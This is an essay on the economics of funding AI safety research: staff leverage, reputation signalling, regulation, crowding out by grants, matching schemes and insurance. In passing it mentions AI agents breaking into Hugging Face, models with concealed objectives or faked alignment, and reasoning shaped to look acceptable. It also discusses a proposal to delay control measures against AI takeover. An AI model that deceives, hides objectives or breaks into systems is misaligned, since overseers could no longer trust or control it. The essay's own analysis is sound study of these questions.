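In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern tested whether scientists accept lower wages in exchange for doing science. They may do so because they enjoy it, which Stern calls the preference effect. The productivity effect pushes wages up, because a company may encourage science to get early access to discoveries it can sell, and may share the extra profit with its scientists. Better scientists also tend to get both more freedom and more money, which can hide a wage discount. Stern therefore compared the job offers that each of a group of young biologists had received, and found that the offers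 that allowed more science paid less.

Scientists differ in how much they value being allowed to publish. *The Price of Silence* surveyed 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that allow or restrict publishing. Some would give up publishing without extra pay, while others wanted a higher salary in return. More able scientists wanted a larger increase, and those who published to advance knowledge wanted more than those who published mainly to improve their job prospects.

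If AI researchers will accept lower salaries to work at a lab with a safety program, the program is part of their pay. Suppose 200 of a lab's researchers would each want another $100,000 a year to work at a lab without one. The program then saves the lab $20 million a year in salaries, even if it never improves a product.

No comparable study of AI researchers seems to exist, but some of them clearly care. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on preparing for AGI, gave limits on publishing as one reason for leaving, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter saying that the world may need the option to buy time to deal with the risks of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Endorsing a letter is much easier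 for a company than giving up chips or time, so this is weaker evidence that staff can get what they want from their employers than it is of what they want.

### Whether automation ends the staff's leverage

*ai safety has 12 months left*, an essay from 2026, argues that staff will soon lose the leverage they get from threatening to leave, which works only if the lab would struggle to replace them. If AI can do 40 percent of a junior safety researcher's job, and that share keeps rising, the threat gets weaker every year. The author guesses that safety talent could stop being scarce in 12 to 18 months.

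The essay also argues that labs will pay less attention to their researchers once they answer to public shareholders. The author expected at least one lab to go public within a year, and Anthropic did so in November. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI would delay its own stock offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

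A commenter on the essay objected that safety researchers may never have had much leverage. If labs fund safety work mainly to keep their star capability researchers happy, it makes no difference whether AI can do a safety researcher's job. The stars' leverage would end only when AI could replace them, and the commenter thinks people would need to have solved the main problem by then. The essay's author half agrees, explaining in a footnote that safety staff benefit because AI researchers in general care about alignment and can leave.

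This objection seems right about who has the leverage, but that leverage may not last long. The forecast of ten research areas described earlier rated capability work as somewhat easier to speed up than safety work. If that is correct, the star researchers could lose their leverage first.

Partial automation could have the opposite effect. Suppose agents take over so much work that only 100 of the 200 researchers who value the safety program remain. If each still wanted an extra $100,000 a year to work at a lab without one, the program would save the lab $10 million a year instead of $20 million. But each of the 100 now directs a large team of agents and earns far more than before. An extra dollar matters less to them, so they might each want $300,000 instead, and the program would save $30 million. Researchers would lose this leverage only when the agents no longer needed anyone to direct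 them.

Automation also changes what a safety program offers its staff. People who like running experiments get less out of a lab where agents run them all, but people who want to see the problem solved may be just as happy if agents solve it. In the survey of life scientists, those who cared about advancing knowledge wanted the most money to give up publishing. If AI researchers are similar, much of the talent motive could remain.

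Employees can also use their leverage more easily for some demands than for others. During Anthropic's dispute with the US government over surveillance and autonomous weapons, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic. The essay describes this as close to the best case, because the moral question was simple and the opponent was obvious. Even so, Anthropic lost government business and OpenAI got the contract. The author doubts that anyone will organize a similar petition about how to test for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

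Employees whose skills are no longer scarce could keep some of their influence by holding shares. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the company's trust, and an employee there could keep voting shares after AI agents had taken over their job. But the shares would also give that employee a reason to want higher profits.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It gave no further details.

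The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also wrote that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

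The case is weak evidence about the talent motive, because a lab might fire three safety researchers for mishandling information even if it badly needed them, or keep them to avoid bad publicity even if it could easily replace them. Similar conflicts occurred long before AI could do the researchers' work. In 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern in which technology companies set up teams to study the harm their products do, then lose enthusiasm and gradually cut the funding. After some employees speak out, the company breaks up the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. The article's examples include Meta and Google's AI ethics team.

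Better evidence would be whether safety researchers' pay is falling relative to capability researchers' pay, and whether labs hire replacements when safety researchers leave. The dismissals could do harm even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct. Employees who aren't sure what they may tell outside evaluators will probably tell them less, and evaluators depend on employees to learn where to look.

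### What published research tells outsiders

A lab may also fund safety research to convince customers, recruits and governments that it is careful. Promises alone aren't very convincing, because a lab gives up nothing until it has to keep them. *ai safety has 12 months left* points out, for example, that Anthropic removed a commitment to a hard pause from its safety policy.

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when an action can reveal something that words can't, using education as his example. If a degree is easier for able people to earn, employers can learn from it who is able, even if the courses teach nothing useful. The signal must be harder or more expensive to send for people who lack the quality it is supposed to show.

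Suppose a reputation for being careful is worth $50 million to both a careful lab and a careless one. An impressive body of safety research costs the careful lab $20 million, but it would cost the careless lab $80 million because good safety researchers don't want to work there and its models keep failing their tests. Only the careful lab publishes, so outsiders can tell the two apart. The following table shows how automation could affect this signal.

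| Situation | Cost to the careful lab | Cost to the careless lab | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | $20 million | $80 million | The careful lab |
| Agents make research ten times cheaper | $2 million | $8 million | Both |
| The same, but outsiders expect ten times as much research | $20 million | $80 million | The careful lab |
| Agents write equally plausible papers for either lab | $2 million | $2 million | Both |
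| The same, but outsiders can expose unsound papers | $2 million | $60 million | The careful lab |

In the second row, both labs publish, so outsiders can't tell from publication which one is careful. They can restore the signal by expecting more research from a careful lab. The careful lab then spends as much as it did before automation and produces ten times as much research. If the research is sound, concern for reputation could therefore lead labs to spend all of the savings on more safety work.

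The fourth row shows a worse case, in which agents can write convincing papers about carelessly trained models. Asking for more papers then doesn't help, because both labs' costs rise together. At 30 times as much research, each lab would have to spend $60 million, and neither would do so. Only the ability to judge quality restores the difference in cost, because the careless lab then has to fix its models before it can publish good results about them.

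Labs do publish some work in a form that outsiders can test. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released most of the datasets OpenAI used to test whether people can catch misbehavior by reading a model's written reasoning, along with code for calculating the score and a method that makes some of the estimates less sensitive to noise. Anyone with access to another model's reasoning can now try the same tests on that model.

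When a lab reports on its own work, bad news is more convincing than good news, even if it takes little effort to write up. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which can teach a model to make its reasoning look acceptable instead of honest. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. A careless lab would be less likely to look for such a mistake or admit it. AI agents could make these mistakes much easier to find, but admitting them would be just as embarrassing.

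Even experts can disagree about what the evidence means. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in public about monitoring the reasoning of OpenAI's models. According to The Next Web (TNW, 2026), both sides had been involved in a 2025 position paper that called such monitoring a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Pachocki promised to write more on the subject, so informed outside criticism can draw out information. But a business choosing between two models can hardly be expected to settle a question on which full-time researchers disagree.

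Most outsiders therefore have to rely on someone else's judgment. A favorable outside review is useful to a lab, but it doesn't satisfy someone who wants to see the evidence. When Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI about its cybersecurity incidents, the company pointed to assessments by METR and Redwood Research. The Office of Rep. Casar (2026) called this response insufficient, partly because OpenAI hadn't released the logs he had asked for.

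Labs also have different reputations with different groups. Nolan quotes Anthropic's warning that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the court case ends. The limits that won it support from other labs' employees hurt its reputation with the government. Google may have an unusually strong reason to avoid accidents. *ai safety has 12 months left* suggests that a major failure at Google could lead regulators to break up the company, though the author isn't sure whether this motive produces alignment research or just better publicity.

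### Which rules require research

A regulation can require a lab to write a document, run a test or achieve a result. Labs can usually write documents and run tests using existing methods, but a required result can force a lab to do research if nobody knows how to achieve it yet.

The European Union's AI Act contains all three kinds of duty. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to document them, evaluate them with up-to-date methods, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society as a whole. The Act's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control over AI as one of these risks.

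The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, has no such powers behind it. As Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain, the name refers to AI in general, and the commitments are voluntary. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes its four layers:

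1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the results.

Three of these layers check the first, and a company could set up all three without discovering anything new. But the first layer also requires companies to ensure that their models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. No lab yet knows how to guarantee that, so a company that took the requirement seriously would need alignment research.

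An executive order from June 2026 gives the US government a chance to review certain frontier models before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that a draft proposed a 90-day window, which the final version cut to 30 days after the industry objected. A month is long enough to run tests but probably too short to develop new ones, so most of the research has to be done before the review begins.

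| Duty | Source | What a lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model | EU AI Act | Records |
| Evaluate the model | EU AI Act | Tests |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | EU AI Act | Research, where known methods fall short |
| Report serious incidents | EU AI Act | Monitoring and records |
| Monitor capabilities and alignment | White House accord | Tests |
| Prevent unintended access to other systems | White House accord | Research, where known methods fall short |
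| Set up an internal team, an outside audit and a board committee | White House accord | Staff and reports |
| Let the government review a model before release | US executive order | Access |

### How cheaper research changes a lab's response to rules

Automation should strengthen the incentive to do research that a binding rule requires. Suppose a lab with a turnover of $50 billion a year could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, and a research project would lower the chance of that fine by 5 percentage points. The project is worth $75 million to the lab. If it costs $100 million, the lab skips it and risks the fine. If agents cut the cost to $20 million, the lab does the research, even though the law hasn't changed. The power to restrict sales could matter even more. If Europe provided a fifth of the lab's revenue, losing that market would cost $10 billion a year in sales.

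Agents also make paperwork easier to produce. A lab could send regulators thousands of pages of automated test results, and regulators might not have enough staff to tell whether the tests measured anything important. Regulation, like reputation, would then encourage good research only if someone outside the lab could judge its quality.

Rules can also discourage a lab from looking for problems. If a lab discovers that a model may have a concealed objective, it has to reduce the risk or explain to the Commission why the risk is acceptable. A lab that never develops a method for detecting concealed objectives avoids this obligation. Requiring labs to use the latest methods helps once somebody has published a good one, but the first lab to publish it raises compliance costs for itself as well as its competitors. Governments could avoid this problem by funding the method themselves or rewarding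 labs that report faults early.

The accord creates a weaker incentive. Gan notes that it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a good result may not improve a lab's reputation. Its main influence may come from laws that could follow, since the signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated it as an achievement in itself, according to Basu. A lab that expects a law might do research now to prepare for it or to show that it isn't needed, but a lab that agrees with Sacks has less reason to hurry.

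### What it would take to pay for the neglected work

Talent, reputation and regulation only have to cover the gap between what research on catastrophic risk costs and what it is otherwise worth to the lab. The earlier $10 million project to detect concealed objectives was worth only $3.5 million to the lab, which left a gap of $6.5 million. If agents leave only $4 million of work for people, the gap falls to $500,000. These motives could then be 90 percent weaker and still be enough for the lab to go ahead.

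The lab could make up the difference if five researchers would each accept $100,000 less to work at a lab that did the project, or if the project cut the chance of a $1.5 billion fine by 1 in 3,000. Staff are the most likely to know why this project matters more than another, but they may be losing bargaining power as research is automated. Reputation is the least likely to help, because few outsiders could tell whether the method worked. Regulation could be the most durable motive if the Commission asks specifically how a developer has looked for concealed objectives. If it accepted any safety research, the lab could submit its work on flattery, which customers already pay for.

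## Whether outside funding adds to developers' safety research or replaces it

If a government or foundation pays for the safety research that labs leave undone, the labs may spend less on safety research themselves. Because of this effect, which economists call crowding out, the grant may add less research than it buys, or none.

### The neutrality result

Suppose Bob gives $60 to plant flowers in a shared square and Sally gives $40. The council then takes $10 from Sally and hands it to Bob. If Bob now gives $70 and Sally $30, the square has the same flowers and each of them has as much left to spend as before. They were content with that outcome before, so they choose it again despite the transfer.

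Peter Warr proved a result of this kind in 1983, and Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986) generalized it in *On the private provision of public goods*. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, review the conditions it needs, which are that everyone involved must already be contributing and nobody can lose more than they were giving. The same logic applies to public spending. If the council taxes Bob and Sally $10 each and spends the $20 on flowers, they cut their gifts by $20 and the total stays at $100.

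In the general model, a foundation's grant makes the contributors better off because the money comes from outside the group, and they use part of that gain to provide more of the public good. If a lab would put 5 cents of every extra dollar it had into safety research, a $10 million grant would increase total spending on that research by $500,000. The other $9.5 million would replace money the lab would have spent on it anyway.

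In the three-lab example, a lab's spending doesn't depend on its wealth, so outside funding can replace it completely. Without a grant, Lab A buys 1.61 units of safety knowledge at $10 billion each. If a foundation buys 1 unit, Lab A buys only 0.61 and the total stays at 1.61. The foundation's grant has saved Lab A $10 billion, which it might put into capability research.

If the foundation buys 3 units, Lab A stops paying, but the total rises to 3 and the risk falls to 0.5 percent. More than half of the $30 billion replaces money Lab A would have spent. The grant is still well worth making, because the expected loss to everyone falls by $1.5 trillion.

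### Why grants often add something

In 1989 the economist James Andreoni proposed that people give to charity partly because they enjoy giving, which he called a warm glow. Sally might want to plant some flowers herself even if the square already had plenty. In that case her gift and the council's aren't perfect substitutes, and she cuts back by less than the council gives.

A lab can have something like a warm-glow motive if it benefits from doing the research itself. For example, it can't attract recruits by pointing to a foundation's papers. But if outsiders publish a method that stops models from flattering users, the lab can use it to improve its products and save the cost of inventing one. Research that improves products is therefore especially easy for a grant to replace.

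Outside funding adds to safety research when it pays for work that no lab would do. The $10 million project to detect concealed objectives was worth only $3.5 million to the lab, so the lab wouldn't fund it, and a foundation that did would add the whole project. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) shows that when there are several public goods, voluntary contributions typically produce too little and the wrong mix. A funder can improve the mix by choosing the neglected goods.

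It is harder to tell whether outside funding adds to a lab's safety research when the lab funds several kinds, because it can move money between them. Suppose a foundation pays for research on prompt injection, and a lab responds by moving the same amount of its own money from prompt injection to deception. The grant has then in effect paid for research on deception, whatever the foundation intended.

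*Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that neutrality also depends on contributors ignoring how their contributions affect the relative prices of private goods. In 1984, the economist Robert Sugden suggested that some people follow a norm of matching what others give. A lab with such a norm would respond to a grant by spending more of its own money on safety research.

Nobody seems to have measured how much AI safety grants replace research that developers would have done themselves. Hazell writes that grantmakers have a strong record of starting valuable organizations and careers that wouldn't otherwise have existed. That is some evidence that grants add to developers' research, though a grantmaker has an interest in believing it. A new organization can also do work that a lab would have done a few months later.

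### Two equilibria

A forum essay from September 2026, *assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, argues that replacement is now a serious problem. Its first argument resembles the neutrality result. A lab funds safety research until another dollar of it brings as much commercial benefit as another dollar of capability research. Someone who does commercially useful safety work, inside or outside the lab, therefore has roughly no effect, because the lab would have paid for the work anyway. The work may even do a small amount of harm if the lab spends the savings on racing faster. Published work can save money for every lab that uses it.

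The argument that outside funding has "roughly no effect" is convincing for research that a frontier developer was about to do, but it is too strong as a general rule. A published method adds safety if it helps a small lab that would never have paid for its own.

The second argument, about public reaction, is that outside work that prevents visible failures may only lead everyone else to do less. Warning signs, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, make companies and governments more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. That leads to fewer warning signs, less awareness and eventually less effort. The essay compares this cycle to a thermostat.

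Outside research could also delay a law. Suppose a government will pass one after the third serious incident, and incidents happen every six months. The law passes after 18 months. If outside research halves the rate of incidents, the law passes after three years. The public suffers three incidents either way, but with the delay, the models are much more capable by the time the law passes.

The essay's author would welcome more warning signs, as long as people contain them, and divides the future into three phases:

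1. AI systems couldn't take over the world even if nobody had measures to control them.
2. They could take over without such measures, but not with them.
3. They could take over despite the measures, so safety depends on whether they are aligned.

Ideally, the author would keep control measures inactive in the first phase, so that failures stay visible, and activate them in the second. Research on ambitious alignment methods is less of a problem, because it may only become useful later and so hides fewer warning signs now. The author mainly recommends funding policy advocacy and ways to verify treaties.

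The author concedes a good deal:

- People who care about catastrophic risk may do better work than a purely commercial lab would pay for. They may also stop a lab from covering up faults in ways that produce deceptive models.
- Some labs may spend money on preventing catastrophe for its own sake.
- Commercial incentives for relevant work were low until recently, so past funders probably didn't lose much by ignoring this kind of replacement.
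- The thermostat is slow and jerky, and governments may do too little or too much.
- Preventing early failures does only a little harm, because small incidents might have prompted labs to prevent the larger ones anyway.
- Advocacy has an equilibrium of its own, since companies can respond with more lobbying. The author expects advocates to gain ground anyway, partly because the public distrusts technology companies.

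The advice about control seems the most dangerous part. Nobody knows when the second phase begins, and the author admits not knowing how long control measures take to put in place. A lab that started too late would have no protection when it first needed it. The harm to people in an incident is also certain, while the law it is meant to prompt may never pass. The argument is a better reason to publicize failures than to leave them unfixed.

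### Matching and conditional pledges

A funder can replace less of a developer's own safety research by paying a share of its cost instead of buying a fixed amount. Suppose the foundation pays half the cost of whatever research Lab A does. A unit now costs Lab A $5 billion, so it keeps buying research until it has ln 10, or about 2.30, units, and the risk falls to 1 percent. The foundation spends $11.5 billion. A plain grant of the same size would have bought 1.15 units and added nothing to the total amount of research.

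The foundation could get the same 2.30 units for less, $3.5 billion, if it paid half the cost of only the research beyond 1.61 units. But it would have to know how much research Lab A would have done alone, and a lab that expected the offer could cut back beforehand to make its starting point look lower.

Funders also attach conditions to their contributions to keep one another from free riding. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Jaan Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a joint grantmaking project, provided that other funders gave $10 million. Tallinn will also contribute at least $5 million to a prize for inspections between frontier labs, and will add $1 for every $2 from others, up to another $5 million. If Bob had offered to pay half of the radio station's cost only if Sally paid the other half, she would have lost the station by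 refusing.

AI developers contribute to some funding pools themselves. The bulletin lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the backers of the UK's Alignment Project, which now has over £27 million. It isn't clear how much each company has given, or whether it would otherwise have spent the money on its own research.

### Risk fees and quadratic matching

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a government program that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the estimated risk of disaster, and use the money to match their spending on safety research. An older US program for nuclear plants instead based its fees on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reward for running the plant carefully.

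The risk estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, respondents earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. They earn the most by answering honestly if most others do the same. Developers still have a reason to understate the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when the government sets that developer's fee.

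Developers would then contribute to the research projects they wanted, and the government would top up each project. The formula, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019, sets a project's total funding at

(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + √*c*₃ + …)²,

where each *c* is one developer's contribution. If one developer gives $9 million, the total is (3)² = $9 million and there is no top-up. If three developers give $1 million, $4 million and $9 million, the total is (1 + 2 + 3)² = $36 million, so the government adds $22 million to their $14 million. At that point an extra dollar from the smallest contributor raises the total by about $6, and an extra dollar from the largest raises it by $2. Labs that would otherwise leave the work to Lab A therefore have a strong reason to join in.

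In the three-lab example, Labs A, B and C would contribute $5.8 billion, $2.1 billion and $0.9 billion, and the government would add $14.3 billion. That pays for 2.30 units, the best amount for the three labs together. The government doesn't need to know how much each lab stands to lose, as it would with a plain match.

The matching solves only the free riding among labs. Trout relies on the fees to make developers count everyone else's losses. If the fees covered the whole expected loss, the same formula would lead to 6.9 units, the best amount for society. But with a 10 percent risk, the expected loss is $10 trillion, ten times what the three labs would lose in a catastrophe. The labs could pay such fees only after most of the research had succeeded, or by training much less until then.

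Quadratic matching is also easy to cheat. A developer that split $9 million equally among nine fake contributors would get (9 × 1)² = $81 million for its project, instead of the $9 million it would get by contributing under its own name. There are only a few frontier developers, so fake ones should be easy to spot, but real ones could easily agree to support each other's projects. Trout recommends defenses against both fake contributors and collusion, and says the mechanisms need more testing.

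Developers might also put their money into research they would have done anyway. They all want models that don't flatter users, so a project to reduce flattery could attract many contributions and a large top-up. The government can reduce this problem by choosing which disasters the survey covers, because research on other problems doesn't lower the fees. Labs could still seek funding for work that their customers already pay for.

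### Research through an insurance pool

An insurer that covers every frontier developer has its own reason to fund research. Suppose a project costs $30 million and would reduce expected claims by $12 million at each of five labs. None of the labs would pay for it alone, and neither would an insurer that covered only one of them. An insurer that covered all five would fund the project because it would reduce its expected claims by $60 million.

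A mutual insurer owned by the developers could fund safety research, but *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one is unlikely to form unless governments require the right kind of insurance. The developers would be paying for the research themselves, so no outside money would replace theirs. They might still cut their separate research budgets, which would do no harm if the joint research were just as good.

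However, the insurer saves money only on losses it covers. If its policies paid at most $5 billion, a project that reduced the chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 10,000 would save the insurer $500,000 and society $10 billion. Insurance should therefore work better for moderate disasters than for the worst ones.

This table compares the designs in the three-lab example. The pool's row assumes that the labs jointly count everything they would lose, not just what a policy covers.

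| Design | Outside money | Labs' money | Units of research | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside funding | $0 | $16.1 billion | 1.61 | 2% |
| Grant for 1 unit | $10 billion | $6.1 billion | 1.61 | 2% |
| Grant for 3 units | $30 billion | $0 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Half of all costs | $11.5 billion | $11.5 billion | 2.30 | 1% |
| Half of costs beyond 1.61 units | $3.5 billion | $19.6 billion | 2.30 | 1% |
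| Quadratic matching | $14.3 billion | $8.7 billion | 2.30 | 1% |
| Joint research through a pool | $0 | $23.0 billion | 2.30 | 1% |

### What automation changes

With agents, outside funders can buy more research without taking scarce specialists from the labs.

Automation also changes which projects labs will do without outside funding. Once agents make the project to detect concealed objectives cheap enough for a lab, a grant for it may only replace the lab's own money. Funders then have to look for work that is still too expensive for a lab, such as projects that need a lot of human checking.

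But cheaper research also makes it easier to outspend a lab. If a unit of research costs $10 billion, a grant in the three-lab example must exceed $16.1 billion to add any research. If a unit costs $100 million, Lab A buys 6.2 units by itself for about $620 million, so any grant above that amount adds research. The listed philanthropists expected to give nearly three times that amount in 2026, though not all of it to research.

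Outside researchers still need computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the developer's training service, Tinker, for safety research on open-weight models. The maximum is slightly more than the estimated cost of one week-long test on larger models in Anthropic's August experiment. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers grants, computing and office space at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

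Access to the best models is harder to buy than computing power. A foundation with $100 million can rent chips from many companies, but it can't study an unreleased model, such as the early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in the August experiment, without the developer's permission. Matching funds could help if the funder made access a condition of the match.

Grantmakers' time is scarce too. Coefficient Giving's call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, seeks "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns", where grants are least likely to replace developers' own work. But *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when the funder has no good applications for filling a gap, filling it takes far more staff time per dollar than its other grantmaking. Coefficient Giving closed a call for proposals to free staff for this work. Automated projects with a clear score could use funding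 with much less grantmaker effort, but they are also the projects labs are most likely to do themselves.

### When funders own AI shares

Outside funding may also disappear when labs cut their own. In October 2026 Austin Chen wrote a list of doubts for a meeting on AI safety strategy, and about five people commented on it. The published version, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), begins with the chance that frontier labs lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter, who would have guessed higher, reported that Claude put the chance at 10 percent.

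Much of the money for AI safety comes from lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, and Austin Chen suspects that Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also depend heavily on AI investments. Anthropic's stock offering, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*), has increased the amount at stake. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic has pledged 5 percent of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of theirs. The company's pledge alone would be worth $75 billion at the offering's valuation, but $15 billion if the shares fell 80 percent.

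In the neutrality result, contributors make up for one another's cuts, which they can't do if they all lose their money at once. A crash would reduce labs' research budgets and donors' gifts together, while a donor whose wealth came from, say, farmland could still step in.

One commenter thought a crash might not matter, because safety funding would be worth much less if AI had stalled. That is plausible if a stall causes the crash. But Austin Chen notes that a government might instead shut down Anthropic in favor of a competitor. Development would then continue with less money for safety.

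Some funders limit their ties to AI companies, mainly to stay independent. The bulletin reports that Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, its main funding partner, by default donate any equity from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Neither policy protects a funder from a fall in AI share prices if its donors hold AI shares elsewhere. Donors could protect their future grants by selling some of those shares now and holding safer assets. They would have less to give if AI shares kept rising, but more in the years when labs were cutting back.
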